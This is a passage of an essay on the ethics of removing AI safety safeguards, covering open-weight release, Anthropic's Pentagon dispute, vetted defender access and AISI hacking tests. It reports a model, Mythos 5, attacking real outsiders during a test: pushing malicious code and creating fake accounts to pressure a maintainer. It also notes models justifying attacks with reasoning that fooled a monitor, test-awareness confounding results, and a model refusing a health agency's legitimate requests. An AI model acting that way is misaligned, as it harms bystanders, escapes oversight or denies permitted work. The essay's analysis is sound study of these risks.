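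Deference can also entrench people who already have power. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* observes that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and his co-authors accept that many advances came from dissidents whose contemporaries disapproved of them, so a strict rule of conformity might have done more harm than good. But unlike many of those dissidents, who mainly risked their own careers or lives, a developer that publishes a dangerous model mainly puts other people at risk.

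A vote among five competing companies would be a poor remedy, since they might all profit from keeping a cheap alternative off the market. Developers have better reason to defer to an independent regulator, provided it must explain its decisions and they can appeal them.

### "If we don't, others will"

A developer that releases a dangerous model can often point to a rival that was about to do the same. The developer might mean that holding back would change nothing, would only delay the harm, or would let a less careful company win.

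Withholding a model prevents no harm if attackers can already get an equivalent one. A prediction that rivals will publish is a weaker excuse. If five developers publish equivalent models in the same week, each can truthfully say that the harm would have happened without it, just as each member of a firing squad can say that the prisoner would have died anyway. If each developer is judged only by the harm its own release added, none is responsible for a harm that all five caused. The prediction can also be self-fulfilling if each developer publishes only because it expects the others to. A developer that wants to avoid this can publicly offer to hold back as long as the others do.

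Restraint usually delays the harm. The best open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, so a frontier developer that keeps its weights private gives defenders roughly that long to prepare. If defenders with early access fix 15% of the remaining serious flaws each month, they will have fixed 56% after five months, and attackers who then get an equivalent model will find fewer than half of the original flaws. Defenders keep this head start if developers delay every new model in the same way.

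The same five-month delay is much less useful in biology. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a capable model might quickly help someone to weaponise a pandemic virus, while defending against one would take years even in the best case. If the defences take three years to build, five months covers about a seventh of the time needed, and a vaccine factory protects nobody until it is finished. A short delay would then be useful mainly for agreeing on a longer one.

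The claim that someone less careful would win resembles an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, a chemist with poor health and small children, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the colleague says, the job will go to a man without such scruples who will pursue the research more eagerly. Utilitarians, who want to produce the most wellbeing, seem bound to tell George to take the job. Williams objects that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that George can't treat his deepest convictions as just another thing to weigh against what another chemist would do.

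Even if Williams is wrong, the colleague's argument gives George a reason to take the job only because he would be less eager than the other man. In the same way, a careful developer can cite a careless rival as a reason to stay in business, or to release a guarded model that attracts the rival's customers. The argument doesn't support removing the developer's own safeguards to keep up, because it would then be doing what it feared the rival would do.

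The one exception is when removing a minor safeguard keeps customers away from a much more harmful model. Suppose a rival's unguarded model would do 100 units of harm if everyone used it. The careful developer's model would do only 20, but its filters annoy people, so only 40% choose it. Total harm is then 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 100, or 68. If dropping one filter raises the model's harm to 30 but its share of users to 90%, total harm falls to 37. But the rival may respond by making its own model more permissive. If that brings the careful developer's share back to 40%, total harm rises to at least 72, more than the original 68.

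Anthropic's own conduct shows the difficulty. The company filed to sell shares to the public weeks after Amodei argued for slowing the development of the most advanced models, according to PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026). In the filing, it warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). A company can want everyone to slow down and refuse to slow down alone without contradicting itself. But it should then support rules that would bind it too, and say what its rivals would have to do for it to stop.

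### Whether withholding models concentrates power

Another argument for release is that powerful models are more dangerous when only a few people control them. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made an early and influential case for this in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to proposals to license the development of the most capable models. He argued that if AI became as powerful as supporters of licensing feared, restricting it would give a small group enormous power over everyone else and could reverse centuries of progress in spreading knowledge and political power. He also argued, as Z.ai later did, that defenders need the same tools as attackers.

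This argument is stronger now than it was in 2023 because models can do much more. If only one company controlled a model that could do the work of thousands of skilled hackers or lobbyists, that company would be hard to hold to account. However, withholding a model concentrates power only if the developer keeps using it or gives chosen partners access, and not if the developer switches it off.

Publishing weights also spreads power less evenly than it may seem. Anyone can download a large model, but a dictatorship or a company with 100,000 specialised chips can run far more copies of it than a village school can. The publisher may also be keeping a better model to itself.

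Elizabeth Seger and colleagues pointed out in *Democratising AI* (2023) that "democratising" can mean letting more people use AI, letting more people build it, sharing its profits or sharing decisions about it. These aims can conflict. A company that publishes a dangerous model lets more people use it, but makes a decision that affects everyone without asking them. Seger and her colleagues therefore give priority to shared decision-making, as the way to settle conflicts among the other three. Governments can also limit the power of closed developers through competition law, outside inspection and public computing centres, without anyone having to publish a dangerous model.

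### The letter in defence of open weights

In July 2026, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, and reports followed that US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter cited earlier for its complaint about undetected failures in closed models. The first signers included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral and Hugging Face. In *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, Constantin (2026) noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing from the list and that, as leading sellers of closed models, they would gain most from a crackdown.

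By 27 July, Google and OpenAI had signed too, leaving Anthropic as the most prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). PPC Land reported 77 signers.

The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology with a handful of providers. It asks the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

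Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. He wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but do little against criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted the government to keep advanced chips from China, stop companies from copying American models on a large scale by training on their answers, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejected the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers.

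Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run their own models, Microsoft rents computing power, and Hugging Face hosts open models. Restrictions on chips and copying would hold back the cheapest competitors to Anthropic's closed models. OpenAI and Google signed the letter even though they also earn most of their AI income from closed models, so commercial interest doesn't fully predict a company's position, though signing a letter requires little sacrifice.

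Amodei's proposal for testing is fairer than a ban because it depends on what a model can do, but it would still be harder on open models. A closed model with weak refusals might pass because of its filters and monitoring, while an open model would have to pass with only the protections that survive release. That reflects a real difference in risk, but it also suits Anthropic, so someone other than Anthropic or its competitors should set the pass mark.

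### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

So far, the developer has wanted to remove a safeguard, but in 2026 the American government wanted one removed and the developer refused. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) were looser than those for the public and allowed offensive hacking and some intelligence work, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the military used Claude.

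In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" terms.

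The two sides met on 24 February. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The supply-chain label is meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

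Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, the official who had written the case for it emailed Amodei that they were "very close" on their draft contract.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures in late March. The appeals court in Washington refused to do the same in April, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

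On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, denied it a fair process and exceeded its powers under the procurement law. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had it, although the government had suggested that the company might disable Claude during an operation. Lin added that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

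On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, according to the opinion quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply-chain risk under the law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

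The majority's worry has some basis, since a model's training can make it refuse requests even if nobody can switch it off. In 2025, the public version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. But this is a reason to test the military version for unwanted refusals rather than to drop two clauses from a contract, since dropping them would not change how the model behaves.

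Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Lin's order blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic, while the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own supply chain. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

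### Whether a government can authorise a removal

The courts are deciding what the government may do to Anthropic, not the moral question of whether Anthropic should have agreed. On that question, the government has a serious case. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a technology company. If every supplier could rule out lawful uses of its products, unelected executives would help to decide how the country defends itself. Thayer (2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*) objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

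An election gives a government authority over some of these matters but not all. How much surveillance a country should allow is a political question, and if the law is out of date, Congress has a better claim to update it than Anthropic does. Whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer is a factual question, which an election can't settle. The people most exposed to autonomous weapons may also live abroad and have no vote in American elections.

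A government's right to decide doesn't oblige everyone to help. A doctor can accept that the state may lawfully execute a prisoner and still refuse to give the injection. If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act and the courts had upheld the move, Anthropic would have been less to blame for what followed, because it would have had little choice. A company that agrees in order to keep a contract worth up to $200 million doesn't have that excuse.

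Requiring both the government and the developer to agree also protects against mistakes. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous use, both will approve it only 1% of the time. But if the government can ask five such developers, it needs only one to say yes, and the chance rises to about 4% (0.1 × 0.41), which is the unilateralist's curse again. After Anthropic refused, OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department (Kapoor, 2026, *US court suspends Pentagon sanctions against Anthropic*). OpenAI's decision limited the practical effect of Anthropic's refusal, but it also weakens the complaint that Anthropic held a veto over the military.

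An elected government's approval can therefore justify removing a safety constraint when the dispute is about values and the law clearly covers the use. When the developer has evidence that the system will fail, the government needs to answer that evidence. Punishing the developer for raising it makes future warnings less likely. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argues that the Washington ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

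### What the public says about the risks

Governments and companies both claim to act for the public, so the public's views matter. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025 and asked how they felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Pew also found that 57% rated AI's risks for society as high, while 25% rated its benefits as high.

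The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, polled 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Of these, 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable, while 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The 64% includes both people who would accept such AI under strict conditions and people who would never accept it, and few technologies could meet the standard of being "proven safe".

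These answers make it hard for a developer to claim that the public has quietly accepted the danger. But they don't show how much risk people would take for a particular benefit, and people worried about AI in daily life may be thinking of jobs or schoolwork. Both polls were limited to people in the United States, and majority approval would not mean that each person at risk had consented. A more useful poll would describe one safeguard, what people would gain without it and the estimated chance of harm, then vary that chance to find where support for removing the safeguard drops sharply.

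## Lifting safeguards for chosen users or for testing

The ambulance service could disconnect the limiters only for crews with extra training, and only on emergency calls, instead of removing them from every vehicle. A developer can likewise lift a safeguard only for a few approved organisations, or only for the length of a test. If that achieves the purpose, the purpose can't justify removing the safeguard for everyone else.

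Suppose a filter stops a model from helping with hacking. Removing it for everyone would let defenders prevent 100 break-ins a year but let attackers commit 80 more, a net gain of 20. Removing it only for 50 vetted organisations would prevent 60 break-ins a year and lead to two more, a net gain of 58. Removing it for everyone is therefore the wrong choice, even though it would prevent more break-ins than it caused.

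The general removal would be better if vetted organisations could prevent only a small share of break-ins. If they prevented just 15, the narrow removal would have a net benefit of 13. This is most likely when the people who need the model are numerous and scattered, as novelists are. Vetting novelists would be pointless, though, because their requests are mostly harmless. It is less likely in hacking, where a few organisations maintain software that billions of people use.

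### Conditions for a limited removal

A limited removal is easier to justify if the purpose requires it, since otherwise the developer takes a risk for a benefit it could have had safely. A test of how well a model can hack needs the filters off, because with them on it would mostly measure the filters. A bank that wants to check its own code needs the hacking filter lifted but not the biology filter.

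Giving access to only a few people also helps, because even rare misuse becomes likely in a large group. If each approved user has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of misusing the model, the chance that at least one does is about 5% with 50 users and over 99% with 5,000.

Nobody knows the true odds of misuse, so monitoring has to continue. A developer that can detect misuse and withdraw access can limit the harm if its estimate is wrong. Anthropic gave up this protection when it supplied Claude to the Pentagon.

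Isolating a test from the outside world answers the objection about consent because it protects strangers on the internet, who, unlike the testers, haven't agreed to the risks. Testers can work on a sealed copy of a network, but a defender protecting a live system can't isolate it as completely and has to rely more on monitoring.

The team should also decide in advance what would make it stop. Otherwise, small risks can add up to a large one, and people with a deadline will find reasons to ignore a warning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for live monitoring and for permission that the developer has to keep renewing. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before letting more staff use Mythos Preview as an agent, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only during later use.

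Finally, the developer or tester should disclose the results. A company that removes a safeguard in private is the only judge of whether it did so safely, and nobody else can learn from its mistakes. The company can still hold back the details of a flaw until someone has fixed it.

Even when all these conditions are met, removing safeguards could still be wrong if the possible harm is large enough. Containment gives little assurance if the system being tested might be able to get around it.

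### Access for approved defenders

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best-known example of vetted access. In April 2026, the company offered Claude Mythos Preview to about a dozen launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the invitation-only programme supplies Mythos 5 for defensive work, without the filters built into Fable 5.

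OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 and is open to more people. Individuals can apply by proving their identity, and companies can apply for whole teams. In April, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. It offered this model at first only to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers, and warned that it might limit access for customers whose use it could not see.

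Some of the clearest evidence of benefit comes from Mozilla, which fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser after Mythos Preview examined the code. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly available model, had found 22, though the two searches may not have been equally thorough. Limited access was the main safeguard on Mythos Preview, so Mozilla could use the model to find these flaws only because Anthropic made an exception.

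The number of repaired flaws doesn't show how many attacks were prevented, because attackers might never have found most of those flaws. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that Mythos Preview was a real advance in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Defenders can use working exploits to decide which flaws to fix first, but attackers need them more. If Epoch is right, its finding strengthens the case for restricting the model and weakens the claim that defenders gain a lot from access.

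Evidence for OpenAI's programme is weaker. The company credits Codex Security with helping to fix more than 3,000 serious flaws, but that is a separate product, so the figure doesn't show the effect of fewer refusals. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also used several leading models to find and fix real faults in a copy of the institute's research platform in two weeks, including a fault that let attackers impersonate other users. AISI doesn't say that it lifted any safeguards for this work, so the benefit may have been available with them on.

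### Who gets left out

Nearly all of Glasswing's launch partners are large American companies. A hospital in Malawi or a three-person software firm was unlikely to be invited, though criminals attack both. This is unfair by Hansson's standard, because the people left out bear some of the risk and get less of the benefit.

People who aren't chosen for access still get some of the benefit. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer. But nobody is checking the booking system that a small clinic paid a local programmer to write. Each published fix can also help attackers work out where the old flaw was, so organisations that update slowly may end up in more danger than before.

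Defenders without access may also turn to open-weight models, as Hugging Face's team did when closed models refused to help it. An access programme is safer when it admits few people, but admitting too few strengthens the case for publishing weights.

One compromise would be to approve organisations that work on behalf of many others, such as a national computer emergency team, which could check the software of every hospital in its country. Adding 200 such teams to the 50 users in the earlier example would raise the chance of at least one misuse from 5% to 22%, which is far below the figure for 5,000 users. Some governments would probably use the model to spy on dissidents, though, so the programme could not admit every country's team. Someone other than the developer should set the rules for admission, because a company would be tempted to favour its customers.

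### The staged release of GPT-2

Developers can also widen access over time. In February 2019, OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion weights, because it feared people would use the model to write fake news and spam. It immediately published a version less than a tenth that size, then larger ones in May and August, while researchers at several universities studied the risks. It released the full model in November, after reporting it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent Brown University graduates had already published their own copy of the full model in August.

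GPT-2 was weak by current standards, and some researchers dismissed the delay as a publicity stunt. The harmless release doesn't prove them right, because OpenAI could not have known in February that it would be harmless, and the public lost little by waiting nine months for a text generator. But the copy from Brown showed that one developer's delay protects people only until someone else builds a similar model.

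Staged release is useful because each stage provides evidence about the next. This works only if any harm becomes visible before the next stage begins, so Z.ai's two-week hold on GLM-5.3 was probably too short for the company to learn much beyond the results of its own tests. The stages also have to be similar, because a model that fails every hacking task provides little evidence about how people would misuse one that succeeds at half of them.

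### What tests without safeguards have found

On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of its hardest hacking test so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberate way in. No model had completed AISI's attack on a small, weakly defended network until April. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the new network took five months to build and that AISI's chief executive had expected it to hold for much longer.

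| Model, with its hacking safeguards off | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve runs are enough to learn a lot here, because if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. It takes only a few trials to show that a model can do something dangerous, compared with the thousands it can take to show that it rarely does.

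The result doesn't show that a customer could use the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra this way, because that version has safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test does show roughly how much hacking ability the safeguards hold back. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, one could match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027, and its users could run it without safeguards.

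The test probably did little to change OpenAI's decisions. The company had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking when it launched the model in November, and AISI's results supported that rating. The results were more useful to everyone else. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their defences now.

### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

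In an earlier test, in July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) asked seven models to complete hacking challenges on simulated networks, such as finding a protected piece of data. It switched off the developers' hacking filters and gave the models access to the open internet without protecting outsiders. Its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs. In ten of them, AI agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test.

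Nine of those ten runs involved Claude Mythos 5, which AISI tested in 43 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only the vigilance of individual people had prevented it.

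Vetting could not have prevented this. It protects against misuse, but everyone running the test was honest and authorized, and the problem was the model's misalignment. Vetting has the same limit in Project Glasswing, whose members also use Mythos 5 without its usual filters. However carefully Anthropic chooses them, they still need to limit what the model can access.

AISI's choices made the behaviour more likely. Errors in the instructions sometimes implied that the challenge had no permitted solution, and AISI had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. These choices don't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the agent targeted real people even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

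In October, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI replayed the scenario in a simulation and gave Mythos 5 up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, although it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person when AISI asked it directly. When AISI also explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

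They then tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had judged its behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. The two models' rates are not fully comparable, because Opus 4.8 often ran out of working memory before finishing. Even so, testers would have been unwise to rely on Anthropic's judgement instead of a barrier.

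Newer Claude models did much better, with rates of 1% or less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think their evidence can't separate the two explanations, because the newer models suspected a test of their behaviour much more often than Mythos 5 did. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, since in 89% of runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

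Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of the 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The company considers this behaviour severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026). Anthropic also notes that AISI deliberately allowed internet access, which was AISI's standard practice at the time but no longer is. Both the model's behaviour and the internet access matter, because either a better-behaved model or a sealed network would have protected the maintainer, and a sealed network would have done so with any model.

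### Which conditions were missing

| Condition | The July test |
|---|---|
| The purpose needs the removal | Met for the filters; doubtful for open internet access |
| Few people have access | Met |
| Monitoring continues | Partly met; general security checks raised the alarm, but nobody was watching the runs live |
| The outside world is shielded | Not met |
| There is a rule for stopping | Partly met; staff ended every run within an hour of the alarm, but nothing stopped an agent that went beyond its task |
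| Results are disclosed | Met, a week after the discovery |

AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. But it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it could probably have provided the tools without giving the agents a way to reach strangers. That would have made the test somewhat less realistic, which seems a small loss if it protects people who had never agreed to take part.

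The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July. AISI might have caught it sooner by monitoring the first few runs more closely. At a rate of nine runs in 43, there would be about a 90% chance of seeing the problem at least once in ten independent runs. The true chance was probably somewhat lower, because some agents used accounts and instructions left by earlier agents, so the runs were not fully independent.

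Live monitoring has to track a model's actions as well as its stated reasons. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming, on poor evidence, that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed a similar incident there, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A barrier that blocks all contact with outsiders doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

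Barriers can also fail by accident. Anthropic found four other incidents in which it had told Claude that a test had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test to the real internet. OpenAI reported a similar error in tests that Irregular ran on OpenAI's models. In November, the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, which advises testers to limit what an agent can access, use passwords that expire quickly and practise emergency shutdowns. It also warns them not to rely only on instructions or on a model's built-in safeguards.

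The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. During the pause, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated "Critical" for hacking. AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) that it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and could now resume most of its work.

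## Telling courage from recklessness

The staff who ran the July test exposed strangers to Mythos 5 while trying to find out how dangerous it was. An admirer might call the staff bold and a critic might call them careless, but both would be judging the staff's character rather than the test. Virtue ethicists think moral judgement should start with character. The same dispute arises whenever someone removes a safeguard from a powerful system and expects credit for courage.

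### Aristotle on courage

In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes courage as a mean between cowardice and rashness. Cowards fear too much, and rash people are too confident about things that really are dangerous. According to the chapter *The motive of courage and the vices opposed to courage*, brave people fear and face the right things, for the right reason, in the right way and at the right time.

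Brave people feel fear. Aristotle thought that somebody who feared nothing, not even earthquakes, would be a sort of madman. In *Courage is concerned with feelings of fear and confidence in battle*, he adds that some fears are noble and that it would be shameful not to have them. A developer is right to fear that a model could help someone start a pandemic, but probably fears the wrong thing if they cripple a tool for novelists because one reviewer disliked a villain's speech.

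Courage also depends on the reason for facing a danger. Brave people act for the sake of something noble, and Aristotle denies that choosing death to escape poverty is brave. A founder who gambles on a dangerous release to avoid bankruptcy is in a similar position, except that the gamble mostly risks other people's lives.

Aristotle also noticed that rash people are eager for danger beforehand but draw back when it arrives, while brave people are quiet beforehand and keen when they have to act. A company that boasts of its daring at a launch and then blames its users for the damage fits his description of rash people.

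*Other things often called "courage"* covers five states that people mistake for courage, several of which are easy to imagine in an AI company. Professional soldiers look brave because experience has taught them which alarms are false, but they run first when the enemy is stronger. Optimists are confident because they have won many times before. Others don't know what they are facing, like the Argives who mistook a Spartan force for a different army and fled when they learned the truth. A developer may likewise be confident because its last ten releases went well, or because it skipped its tests and doesn't know the risks.

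Häggström thinks a macho "we can handle it" culture is one reason AI companies press on. He suspects that other reasons are commercial pressure and each company's belief that the world will be better off if that company builds superintelligence first. People with these motives may feel very brave, but by Aristotle's standard that feeling is little evidence of courage.

### The legal test of recklessness

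The *Model Penal Code*, on which many American states based their criminal laws, defines a reckless person as one who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of a harm the law forbids. Ignoring the risk must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would act in the same situation. The test is useful for moral judgement even where no court would apply it.

"Consciously" excludes people who were unaware of the risk. If they should have been aware of it, they are negligent, which is a lesser fault. Leaders of AI companies can't claim to be unaware of the general danger. Häggström points out that OpenAI's Sam Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", that Amodei has put the risk at 10% to 25%, and that both signed a 2023 statement on extinction. But someone can know that AI is dangerous without knowing that a particular release is.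 A hobbyist who honestly believes an altered model is harmless may be only negligent.

This seems to reward developers for not testing, since a developer that never looks for a danger can say it never knew of one. The excuse fails if the developer skipped the test out of fear of the result, since it was then already aware of a risk.

"Substantial" is harder to apply, because the Code gives no number. The Code requires juries to consider the nature of the risk as well as its degree, so the size of the possible harm should matter as well as its probability. If only probability mattered, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would be too small to count. Lawyers disagree about whether "substantial" and "unjustifiable" are separate requirements or whether a smaller risk can qualify when the reason for taking it is worse.

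A very high risk can be justifiable. Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Code's drafter on a surgeon whose operation will very probably kill the patient. The surgeon isn't reckless if he reasonably thinks the patient has "no other, safer chance". The drafter admitted that no wording could settle the final judgement without begging the question, so the jury has to decide whether the conduct deserves condemnation.

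The last requirement, a gross deviation, means that ordinary lapses are not reckless. The standard is a law-abiding person's conduct rather than a typical competitor's, so a developer may fall short of it even if its rivals have dropped the same monitor. Under this test, the staff who left internet access open in July look more negligent than reckless, unless they had seen the danger to outsiders and decided to ignore it.

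New Jersey judges give juries almost the same test when someone is accused of recklessly causing a death (New Jersey Courts, *Reckless Manslaughter*). Manslaughter requires a death, but a person can be reckless without causing one. A driver who races through a red light and hits nobody is as reckless as one who does the same and kills a cyclist.

### Staking other people's lives

Aristotle's main example of courage is a soldier who faces his own death. A developer that removes safeguards risks the lives of other people, who may never have heard of the company, so "courageous" is an odd way to describe the decision.

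Häggström's taxi driver, who wants to jump a bridge as it opens, at least asks his passengers first. A passenger with 40 years left to live would lose an average of 1% of that time, or about 146 days, to save five minutes. Even if waiting at the bridge were as bad as being dead for five minutes, the jump would be worthwhile only if the risk of death were below about one in four million.

Häggström compares the driver with Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, and finds three differences. Nobody knows the probability of disaster from an AI model, far more is at stake, and Altman hasn't asked the people he might endanger for their consent. Häggström thinks each of these gives Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. This is clearest for consent. Greater stakes are also a reason to release the model, because the possible good is larger too.

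The driver would be reckless even though he would be in the car when it jumped. Developers can sometimes also say that they share the danger, since an AI that killed everyone would kill them too. Sharing the danger suggests that they sincerely believe the risk is low, but it doesn't give them permission to impose it on others. They also don't share most of the smaller dangers. For example, if criminals use a published model to shut down a hospital, the patients harmed are unlikely to include the developer's staff.

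People in other jobs also take deadly risks, sometimes with other people's lives, and we don't call all of them reckless.

| Person | Who might die | Why the risk can be acceptable | What would make it reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | A patient who has agreed | The disease is worse, and no safer treatment exists | Ignoring a safer treatment, or a patient's refusal |
| Test pilot | Mainly the pilot, who volunteered | Engineers have checked what they can on the ground | Taking passengers, or flying over a city instead of a desert |
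| Wartime commander | Soldiers under orders, and civilians | Doing nothing would let the enemy kill more people | Attacking for glory, or ignoring a safer route |

Bostrom justifies the risks of AI by comparing them to those of surgery, but here the patient is all of humanity, which hasn't agreed to the operation. A researcher who switches off refusals in a sealed laboratory is much like a test pilot flying alone, whereas publishing the same system would expose everyone to the risk.

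The commander is the closest match, because he has to risk the lives of people he can't ask individually. But his authority comes from a state, and he can face a court martial. His orders also don't make his soldiers brave. Aristotle says men who fight because their commander has dug a trench behind them act under compulsion. People exposed to a dangerous release are in a similar position, because nobody has given them a choice.

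A commander may need courage to order a justified attack, knowing that he will have to answer for the dead, but his courage doesn't make the attack justified. Likewise, a developer's courage can't make up for a bad plan to remove an AI's safety constraints.

### The case for boldness

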